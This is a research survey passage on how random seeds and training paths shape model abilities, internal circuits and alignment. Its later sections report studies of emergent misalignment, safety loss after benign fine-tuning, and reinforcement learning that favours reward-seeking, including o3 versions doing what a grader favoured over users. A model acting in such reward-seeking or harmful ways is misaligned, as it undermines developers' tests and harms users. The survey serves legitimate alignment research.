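### Abilities that only some seeds learn

Models with similar average scores can differ greatly in a single ability. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and it appears suddenly in larger ones. Some think that models need a certain size to learn such an ability, while others attribute the sudden jump to tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these jumps come from gradual changes in the chance that a training run learns the ability.

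Small transformers were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each size, and tested on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. The exception was among the smallest models, where those with one layer never succeeded at 40 digits and a successful group appeared abruptly at three layers. This task does seem to require a minimum model size, but that size is well below the one at which most runs succeed.

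The researchers found the same kind of split in grammar. They trained models on artificial English in which every example of turning a statement into a question fits both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a shortcut, which moves the first one. Both rules turn "The dog does bark" into "Does the dog bark?", but they give different questions for "The dog that can swim does bark". The correct rule gives "Does the dog that can swim bark?", and the shortcut gives "Can the dog that swim does bark?"

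Of 80 models trained with six layers, most scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the rules, and some scored 0%. Models with three layers mostly scored about 70%, so they did not apply either rule consistently. The larger models were more consistent individually but differed more from each other. This is underspecification, as with the maze agents, because the training questions do not determine which rule is right. Other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other, and having more that favoured the correct rule made it more likely that a model would learn it. Even when all of these sentences favoured the correct rule, some models learned the shortcut.

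Pre-training a large model 80 times would cost too much, so for their tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Zhao and colleagues randomized part of an existing model. They made 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, gave each copy new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on news articles mixed with exam questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near 0. At 10%, the copies fell into two groups, one near 0 and one at or above 25%, the score from guessing. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or higher. With 1.5 billion parameters, all 80 copies reached that level when questions made up 10% of the data.

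The copies that scored near 0 did worse than guessing because they did not produce answers in the required format. The split in scores therefore mostly reflects differences in following the format, not in knowledge of the subjects. The copies also shared nearly all their initial weights, so models from separate pre-training runs might differ more.

All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the two groups. For addition, the runs still formed two groups when the researchers measured the model's highest loss on any token of the correct answer, which changes smoothly as a model improves. Loss on the exam and grammar tests also split the runs into two groups. The distribution of ordinary training loss across seeds, however, had a single smooth peak, so that loss could not be used to tell which runs had learned the ability.

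### How a gradual change can look like a jump

Suppose a failed run scores 0% on some test, a successful run scores 90%, and each doubling of the model's size raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many seeds | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 8 | 80% | 72% | 90% |

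The average score rises steadily with size, while the most common score jumps from 0% to 90% between sizes 2 and 4. A laboratory that trains one model of each size sees only scores of 0% and 90%. There is a 54% chance that its models fail up to some size and succeed at every larger size, which looks like an ability that appears at a threshold. Where that threshold appears is partly luck. The jump comes between sizes 2 and 4 in 23% of cases, and at each of the other two steps in 15%. There is also a 39% chance that a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded.

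Using the same seed at every size would not help. Zhao and colleagues point out that the same seed gives models of different sizes unrelated initial weights, so each model is still a separate random draw.

### Learning where to look

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten Pythia seeds at each of the five sizes to study what changes inside a model when an ability appears. In one test, the model reads the numbers from 1 to 9, then from 1 to 8, and has to predict 9. Runs of the same size learned this at very different points in training. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all 20 models with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

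The researchers then took two saved copies of the same model, one from just before the ability appeared and one from just after. They ran the earlier copy with some of its attention patterns replaced by those of the later copy. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier copy could therefore already do much of the remaining computation, but its heads were not yet attending to the right tokens. The researchers picked the heads that individually raised the probability of the correct answer most, which favored a large recovery. Replacing other parts of the model in the same way would show whether attention was the only thing missing.

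A second experiment gives stronger evidence that attention is the obstacle. Small transformers had to compute output bits that each depended on a few of 16 input bits. When each output depended on eight inputs, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 steps when the researchers pushed its attention heads towards the relevant inputs.

Models with more heads also learned better, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for useful patterns independently. If each head finds a given pattern with probability q, the chance that at least one of n heads finds it is

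1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 5%, the chance of success is 34% for 8 heads and 81% for 32. Adding heads would therefore raise it gradually, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, even though each run either finds the pattern or does not. This is only a rough model, because real heads affect one another and many abilities need several heads.

### Which attention heads recur

If an ability depends on certain attention patterns, it matters whether models trained from other seeds learn the same patterns. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of 26 designs, using 50 seeds for each design with two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each 12-layer design.

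To compare a head in one run with a head in another, they gave both models the same 100 prompts and calculated the cosine similarity of the two attention patterns, which is 1 when the patterns match exactly. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so they compared each head with every head in the same layer of the other run and kept the best match. A head's stability is the average of these best matches over all the other runs:

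S(h) = (1/(N − 1)) Σₙ maxⱼ s(h, hⱼ),

where N is the number of runs, the sum covers the other runs, hⱼ is a head in the same layer of run n, and s is the average similarity over the prompts.

In one eight-layer design, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models. In later layers, removing an unstable head did relatively more damage to the model's predictions, although the correlations were small and noisy.

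Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that shrinks weights in a separate step, made heads in the deeper models clearly more stable and hardly affected performance. As with entropy regularisation in Hanabi, a training setting changed how much models from different seeds differed on the same task.

Some of the dip may come from the way Bali and colleagues measured stability. Heads in the early and late layers resembled the other heads in their own layer. If all the heads in a layer are nearly alike, it is easy to match each one closely to a head in another run. The middle-layer heads were the most distinctive, so they had fewer chances of a good match. Subtracting the similarity between heads within one model would show how much of the dip remains.

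Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, but the measure can fall without any change in how the heads behave. Suppose one head spreads its weight evenly over all the tokens so far, and another always puts its full weight on a single token. On a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is

√[(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n].

This is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50, although the two heads follow the same rules in both cases.

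*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studied 1-back attention heads, which put most of their weight on the preceding token, across nine Pythia seeds at each of four sizes. Strong 1-back heads appeared in all four sizes after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. In larger models, they appeared slightly earlier and put more weight on the preceding token. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest models, for example, they tended to form in the third layer for some seeds and the fourth for others.

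This regular timing could be consistent with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that models trained from different seeds learn to repeat a sequence at very different times, because Trott tracked only the strongest 1-back head in each model. A model may have one such head early and still lack the other heads needed to repeat a sequence. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether the model relies on them.

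### Matching features by rotation

Two models can hold the same information in different directions of the residual stream. If the residual stream had only two numbers, for example, one model might mark a plural noun by raising the first number and another by raising the second. A 90° rotation turns one arrangement into the other. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting all the weights that read from it or write to it leaves a transformer's output unchanged, apart from complications in how some models rescale their activity. Random initial weights therefore give each seed an arbitrary orientation, much as they give each network an arbitrary order of hidden units.

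McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that most of the internal difference between seeds is a rotation, based on a tiny transformer that checks brackets and nine Pythia seeds with 70 million parameters. McCann used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An autoencoder trained on one seed worked badly on the others, with explained variance ranging from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the place in the network. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. Applying a single rotation for each pair of models at each place raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99.

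These figures do not show that the features themselves match. In the bracket model, the autoencoder also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activity, so a rotation that only lines up the main directions of variation could produce a high score. Checking whether each feature responds to the same tokens in both models is more informative. In the Pythia models, the average correlation between a feature's responses in the two models was almost zero before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, which is a real but partial match.

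Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When each Pythia seed had its own autoencoder, at least 99% of the features in the middle layers had a match in another seed's dictionary without any rotation. The best matches had an average cosine similarity above 0.9. If the directions were unrelated, the best of about 4,000 candidates in a space of this size would typically reach only 0.16. The autoencoders may have started from the same random directions, many of which barely moved in training. Those directions would then match regardless of what the language models had learned.

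The rotation did not make the components match either. In the bracket model, no alignment that McCann tried brought the weights of two seeds close together. The effects of removing each component were only moderately correlated between seeds, at 0.52 to 0.69.

A rotation also cannot explain why attention heads differ. An attention pattern is only the weight each token gives to the others, which does not depend on the orientation of the residual stream. Bali and colleagues used a measure that ignores rotations and found that the residual stream was more stable across seeds than the heads. Both studies are therefore consistent with models trained from different seeds having similar information in the residual stream but differing more in the components that put it there.

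### Using a circuit from one model

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, so nobody knows whether another seed has the same circuit. The universality hypothesis suggests that it should, but the answer depends on what "the same" means. Trott lists five ways two circuits can correspond: what they do, when they form in training, where they are, how they connect to other parts, and what geometric form they take.

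If a researcher finds a 1-back head in the third layer of one model, Trott's results make it reasonable to expect a similar head in another seed, formed at about the same point in training but not necessarily in the same layer. The head's number within its layer is arbitrary. For a more specialised head in the middle layers, the researcher would have to check other seeds before expecting even a similar attention pattern.

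Tools that depend on directions, such as steering vectors, need more care. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activity to change its output, for instance to make the text more positive. McCann built three steering vectors on one Pythia seed and applied them unchanged to others. The vectors altered the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's, probably because they disrupted unrelated information. McCann recommends rotating the vector first but did not report testing this on the Pythia models.

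Even within one model, a circuit may not cover every example of a task. Baherwani and colleagues identified the 16 most important heads for each example of the repetition task in seven models with 410 million parameters. Two examples shared between 2 and 10 of these heads, depending on the seed, and 6 on average. Two random lists would have shared one or two.

### When the tool gives different answers

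When models trained from different seeds appear to have different features, the interpretability tool may be the cause. Many of these tools are networks that start from random weights, so training the same tool twice can find different features in the same model. Biderman and colleagues note this problem for sparse autoencoders.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured it by running their tools repeatedly on one language model with 67 million parameters. Because the model never changed, every difference came from the tools. Their own method, VPD, splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple parts,

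W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each vector v picks out a direction to read from and each u a direction to write to. Training favours parts that the model needs only occasionally and that researchers can remove when they are not needed. The researchers compared VPD with transcoders, which are networks that imitate a layer using a small number of active features. They matched each part or feature from one run with the most similar one from another run and averaged the cosine similarities:

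| What they compared between two runs on the same model | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD, writing directions (u) | 0.48 |
| VPD, reading directions (v) | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole parts (uvᵀ) | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained to copy each layer's output | 0.81 |

After training, VPD's reading and writing directions had average best matches of 0.48 and 0.52, compared with about 0.13 before training, so two runs find partly the same structure. The figure for whole parts is low in part because the similarity of two parts is the similarity of their reading directions multiplied by that of their writing directions, and 0.48 × 0.52 is only 0.25.

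A consistent tool can still be wrong, since a tool that always returned the same meaningless parts would score 1. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, and they think it matters more that the parts reflect how the model computes its output. If many decompositions are equally accurate, the Rashomon effect also applies to explanations of a single model.

Researchers can separate the two kinds of variation by running the tool several times on each of several models. If two runs on the same model have an average similarity of 0.50 and runs on models from different seeds average 0.48, almost all the apparent difference between seeds comes from the tool. If the second average is 0.20, the seeds do differ by this measure. For tools that work with directions, researchers would first have to rotate the models into alignment. Repeated tests of the same robot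 policy served the same purpose in Cowling's experiments.

Bali and colleagues did not have this problem, because they calculated attention patterns directly from the models. But they compared one head at a time, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that the parts of attention layers in their model usually spanned several heads. If two models trained from different seeds divide the same computation among their heads differently, no single head will have a close match in the other model. Comparing groups of heads across seeds would show how much of the instability in the middle layers comes from such differences.

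### From small models to large ones

The largest models in PolyPythias have 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that trained Llama-2-7B, which is about 17 times larger, from ten seeds, but that team did not release the saved models. McCann has not tested the rotation on models with 10 billion parameters or more, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that their results cover only elementary abilities in models with fewer than 1 billion parameters.

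Larger models seem likely to agree more across seeds, because their predictions reconverge faster late in training and more of their seeds learn any given simple ability. But Bali and colleagues found that middle-layer heads varied more in deeper models, so it would be risky to assume that large models with similar behaviour also have similar circuits.

Increasing model size may also shift the differences between seeds to harder abilities instead of removing them. Nearly every model with 410 million parameters can repeat a sequence, but only some may manage a harder task. The same could be true of much larger models and much harder tasks. A developer that can afford only one run at the largest size would see whether that run had learned the ability, but not how likely a run was to learn it. Pre-training runs alone also would not show how seeds affect a model's safety after fine-tuning.

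Training many small models from different seeds could give some warning of a new ability. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a few small models learned to add longer numbers well before most models of their size could. Finding such a model may take many seeds, as with the rare maze agents, but even one would show that models of that size can learn the ability. It would not guarantee that larger models will learn it more often. On the counting task, making the network wider lowered the chance of success over part of the range of widths, even though the successful runs kept improving.

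## Whether a language model's alignment depends on the training run

Pre-training produces a model that continues text. Developers then turn it into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and usually with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers the model writes itself. They hope the result is aligned, meaning that it behaves as they intend, including in situations they did not test. If they repeated the training with another seed, the second model may or may not be as well aligned as the first.

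### Path dependence

Path dependence is the extent to which a model's final behaviour depends on the details of its training. Some of these details are random, such as the initial weights, and others are chosen, such as the order in which the model learns two skills.

If path dependence is low, separate training runs produce similar models. Researchers can then predict a model's alignment from its data and objective without following its training, and two laboratories using roughly the same recipe will get roughly the same alignment. But safety work early in training would achieve little, because later training may replace the circuits it corrected. A model that answers honestly halfway through training may stop doing so if the circuits responsible are replaced.

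If path dependence is high, early differences between training runs persist. A test halfway through training is a good guide to the final model, and the effects of early corrections and accidents can last. A laboratory that copies a successful training recipe may get a model that has the same test scores but behaves differently in new situations, so it would have to check every model separately.

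The training run may affect some traits of a model and not others. Language models trained from different seeds usually reach a very similar loss, but in the grammar experiments some applied the correct rule to unfamiliar sentences and others applied a shortcut. Even when seeds lead to different results, early tests may not be useful, because runs might stay alike for most of training and diverge only near the end.

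### Why agreement between seeds is not enough

Training many seeds can fail to reveal path dependence. Suppose that all but one in 10¹⁵ seeds lead to the same outcome. An experiment that varies only the seed would almost certainly miss the exception, but a small deliberate change might reach it easily. Picking out an outcome this rare takes log₂(10¹⁵), or about 50 bits of information, and an experimenter can supply that much with one simple instruction.

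In a toy example, a network with two layers of 500 units learns to classify points, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights for about the first 100 steps and none after that. It draws a different boundary between the classes than a network trained without the penalty, and the difference remains at least 5,000 steps later.

A training process could give very consistent results across seeds and still be easy to steer. Repeating a run with new seeds shows whether another laboratory would get the same result from the same recipe, while deliberately changing the early training shows whether developers could steer the model to a different result. Some researchers would not call the effect of such changes path dependence, because ordinary runs never take the unusual path, but this disagreement is mostly about the term.

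Two earlier experiments support the same conclusion. Qian and Pehlevan used a penalty to force recurrent networks into new solutions, but they applied it throughout training, so their result does not show that the effect of a brief early intervention would last. Brown and Young's maze agents are better evidence of a lasting effect, since their first goal still influenced them after they had trained on a second.

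### Paths between fine-tuned models

Another approach is to look at the loss along paths through weight space between two trained models. Two models are mode-connected if some path joins them without the loss rising along the way, and linearly connected if the straight line between them is such a path. Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and its loss is (x² + y² − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The models (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are mode-connected by the circle but not linearly connected, because the straight line between them passes through (0, 0), where the loss is 1.

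*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* uses linear connections to argue that fine-tuning large language models is path-dependent. The argument has three steps:

1. Models that are linearly connected tend to work in similar ways. Experiments on image classifiers found that connected models relied on the same properties of the input, and connected versions of BERT, an early language model, generalised similarly to new kinds of text.
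2. Longer pre-training makes connections more likely. Fine-tuned copies of BERT are often disconnected, while copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pre-training on more data, are usually connected.
3. The largest language models see most of their training text only once and finish pre-training far from convergence, the point where further training would barely lower the loss. In this respect they resemble BERT, so different fine-tuning runs should produce models that work differently and generalise differently.

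A possible explanation is that a briefly trained model has many half-developed features that fine-tuning could build on, while a thoroughly trained one has a single set that is clearly the most useful, so every run builds on it.

The author wrote the argument in about two hours, calls it speculative and says experiments could test it. The third step is the weakest because it treats distance from convergence as the property that matters, although BERT and the largest models also differ enormously in size and data. The argument also suggests that smaller models trained on more data, such as Chinchilla and LLaMA, may be more consistent than GPT-3, so the answer may differ among large models. Some of the evidence for the second step comes from experiments that each used only one pair of models.

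A missing connection can also be misleading, because reordering a network's hidden units usually breaks the straight-line connection to the original without changing the function the network computes. This matters less in fine-tuning, where all the copies start from the same pre-trained weights, so their units are already in the same order.

### Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues tested how much this depends on the seed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of ordinary questions and answers, without safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and data with five seeds. After each of five epochs (passes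 through the data), they gave the model 440 unsafe requests. The harmfulness score is the share of these requests that the model fulfilled, as judged by another language model.

Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, whatever the seed, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the score was 0.73 for one seed and 0.82 for another, a difference of about 40 requests.

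Part of that gap may be due to chance in testing. The extreme case seems to come from tests at temperature 0.7, where the model picks its words partly at random. If five equally harmful models each had a 77.5% chance of fulfilling any request, their scores would have a standard error of about 0.02, and the highest and lowest would differ by at least 0.09 about 1% of the time. But this was the largest gap in 20 such comparisons (two models, two datasets and five epochs), and the chance of at least one gap this large in 20 is about one in five. The true chance is lower because a model fulfils some requests nearly every time and refuses others nearly every time, which makes its total score vary less.

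Fraser and colleagues also tested every model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable word. The scores still varied, which at this setting can only be due to the training seed. The seeds therefore differed on these 440 requests, but their ranking might not hold on new requests, as with the "lucky" seeds in image classification.

The data had a clearer effect than the seed. When Fraser and colleagues kept the Llama model's training questions but replaced the human answers with the model's own, the model ended up only slightly more harmful than it was originally. A developer could therefore predict from the data that ordinary fine-tuning would make these models less safe, but not exactly how much less safe a particular run would make them.

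Five seeds are enough to show moderate, common variation, but not rare outliers like the one maze agent in 512. The score also measures only whether a model complies with harmful requests, so two models with the same score could behave very differently when acting on their own.

### Looking for a solution without broad misalignment

A model fine-tuned to write insecure code or give reckless financial advice may also begin to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning data covers only a narrow subject, so it seems possible for a model to learn the bad code or advice without changing how it answers other questions.

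Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under different learning-rate schedules. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Some schedules lowered it smoothly, and others repeatedly raised it again, which can push a model out of one solution and into another. The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which A had learned the financial data better than B but was also better aligned on other questions. If s is a run's alignment score and ℓ its training loss, their measure is

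D = max (s_A − s_B), over all pairs with ℓ_A < ℓ_B and s_A > s_B.

The condition on the loss matters because a model that has barely learned the bad advice is usually better aligned. In most of the experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

D was small, and it shrank roughly as a power law in the number of test answers. Noise would produce this pattern, since the largest of several random differences is above zero even when all runs are equally aligned. If one run had really been five points better than another with a higher loss, D would have levelled off near five.

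This is good evidence that these schedules did not produce a clearly better-aligned model, but much weaker evidence that no such model exists. The search covered one model and one dataset, and the schedules changed how training moved through weight space without favouring aligned solutions. Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that cause the same broad misalignment. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model learns general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject. The narrow solution is therefore harder to reach and less stable, but this doesn't show that training can't reach it. A stronger search would be to penalise harmful answers to unrelated questions during fine-tuning, then remove the penalty and check whether the model stayed aligned.

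Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that the starting model shapes the outcome. They measured a model's internal activity on each test question before the narrow fine-tuning, and could use it to predict 20% to 50% of the variance in how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. This helps predict which questions get misaligned answers from a given model, but not how much one run differs from another.

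### Reinforcement learning can amplify chance

In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from answers it wrote itself, so chance differences can grow as they did in the Breakout runs.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, chose its own rewards. After each answer, the model gave itself a score from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and training made highly scored answers more likely. Zhong trained 60 seeds, 30 with each of two ways of asking for the score. All started from the same model and saw the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, but they ended up with very different personas. Some claimed human-like feelings, one type spoke as a Party loyalist, and another praised its own answers as worthy of full marks.

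Some of the apparent differences are shallow. Many of the trained models said "yes" to almost any question, including whether they were conscious. Zhong also calls the work a toy project. The 60 models are not equally good policies in the usual sense, because each judged itself and there was no common score. The experiment shows how much runs can differ when the reward constrains almost nothing. A reward for correct answers to mathematics problems constrains more, but it still does not determine the model's tone, its opinions or its reasons for giving a correct answer.

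### How a trait spreads during reinforcement learning

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread. The researchers tested the framework across different models and reinforcement learning set-ups. They aim to replace qualitative arguments about misaligned traits with measurements, so that developers can address the pressure that causes a trait. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

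The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple equation, inspired by population genetics, for how a behaviour spreads. It applies to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

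Suppose a fraction π of answers show some behaviour, and their rewards are on average g standard deviations higher than those of the other answers. Advantages average zero within a group, so the behaviour's mean advantage is (1 − π)g and that of the alternatives is −πg. Each batch changes the log-weight of a behaviour (the logarithm of its relative probability) by its share of the answers times its mean advantage times a learning constant κη. The behaviour therefore gains κηgπ(1 − π) and the alternatives lose the same amount. If L = ln(π/(1 − π)) is the log-odds of the behaviour, then

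dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π),

where t counts batches. A rare behaviour spreads slowly even if it earns much more reward, because few answers contain it and training seldom reinforces it. The table shows the result for three starting points with the same g. One unit of training is 1/(2κηg) batches.

| Share of answers at the start | Training needed to reach 50% | Share after 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 units | 97% |
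| 1% | 108 units | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1,013 units | 0.1% |

The same pressure that takes one behaviour from 10% to 97% leaves another near 2%. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also describes "rich-get-richer dynamics" of this kind. If two fine-tuned models pass the same tests but one shows a trait in 10% of its answers and the other in 1%, identical reinforcement learning could make them very different. This path dependence can be measured and partly predicted.

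The *Beam Model Technical Report* tested the equation by fitting the learning constant to a single run, then predicting from the fine-tuned model how much reward it would gain in other parts of the training. Predictions based on both a behaviour's frequency and its reward were better than those based on frequency alone. But the equation describes the average trend. If two behaviours earn the same reward, g is zero and the equation predicts no change. Any change then comes from chance, for example if one behaviour happens to appear in answers that scored well for other reasons. Differences between seeds are therefore most likely in traits that the reward neither favours nor discourages.

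### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The equation also helps explain why varied training might favour a general strategy, although this calculation is much cruder than a full theory would need. Suppose a model trains in several environments. In each one, 10% of its answers use a specialised habit that earns high reward only there. Another 1% come from reward-seeking, where the model works out what the grader wants and does it. The specialised habits and reward-seeking have the same advantage g.

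With one environment, the specialised habit reaches 50% after 13 units of training, long before reward-seeking does. When the same total training is split across 20 environments, reward-seeking is trained in all of them and reaches 50% after 108 units. By then each specialised habit has had only 5.4 units and has risen to about 17%. Reward-seeking reaches 50% first when there are more than about eight environments. If it starts at 0.1% instead, that threshold is about 76.

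*Physics of RL* found a similar trade-off in a different toy model. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for reward-seeking to dominate, and the boundary was close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

The calculation with 20 environments ignores competition between reward-seeking and specialised habits. Once a specialised habit is common, its answers raise the average reward, so reward-seeking loses most of its advantage. The calculation also assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over completely to all the others. If a model learned separately to please the grader of its code and the grader of its essays, these would be two more specialised habits, and a variety of environments would not help them.

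Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and used invented documents to teach each one that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways to say why. Neither experiment shows how much the result would vary across reinforcement learning runs with different seeds.

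### When every run learns the same unwanted trait

Separate training runs can converge on bad behaviour. All of Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuned models became more harmful, and none of the learning-rate schedules avoided emergent misalignment. If varied training does favour reward-seeking, more variety could make separate runs both more alike and less aligned.

Whether alignment varies between training runs affects what a developer can do about a bad result. Suppose 20% of runs produce a model with a dangerous trait, and a test catches 90% of these models without ever rejecting a good one. A developer who retrains until a model passes ends up with a dangerous one about 2.4% of the time. If every run produces the trait, the developer will need ten runs on average to get a pass, and the model that passes will still be dangerous. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised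 fine-tuning* makes the related point that using interpretability to filter models works only if the models are diverse enough for some to pass and some to fail.

If an unwanted trait appears in every training run, fixing it requires changing the data, the reward or the starting model. Retraining with a new seed helps only if the trait depends on the seed. A developer who sees such a trait in one model therefore needs to know whether it depends on the seed, and one way to find out is to run the training again with a different seed.

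### What one run can show

When a developer trains a model only once, tests of it provide valid evidence about that model, however path-dependent its training was, but little evidence about the training process. If that single run produces a well-behaved model, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of runs that would produce a misbehaving model is 95%.

A bad result is more informative than a good one. Suppose a recipe produces a misaligned model in either 5% or 50% of runs, and a developer doesn't know which. Seeing one misaligned model shifts the odds towards 50% by a factor of ten, while seeing one well-behaved model shifts them towards 5% by a factor of less than two.

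Developers can learn more by repeating only the cheaper stages. If A is a measure of alignment and P stands for the randomness of pre-training, then

Var(A) = E[Var(A | P)] + Var(E[A | P]).

The first term is the average variation between fine-tuning runs that start from the same pre-trained model. The second is the variation between pre-trained models in the average result of fine-tuning. Ten fine-tuning runs from one pre-trained model give an estimate of the first term, but only for that model. Estimating the second term requires at least two pre-trained models. Developers could use smaller models for this, but they would have to assume that the variation is similar at the larger size.

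A developer can also use saved copies from the single run to measure how common a trait is before reinforcement learning and how much reward it earns, then check whether it spreads as the equation predicts. If it does, the trait probably has a cause that would act on other runs too. If a trait becomes common without earning extra reward, chance is a more likely explanation. It would then be worth repeating the reinforcement learning from the same starting point before assuming that the next model will share the trait.
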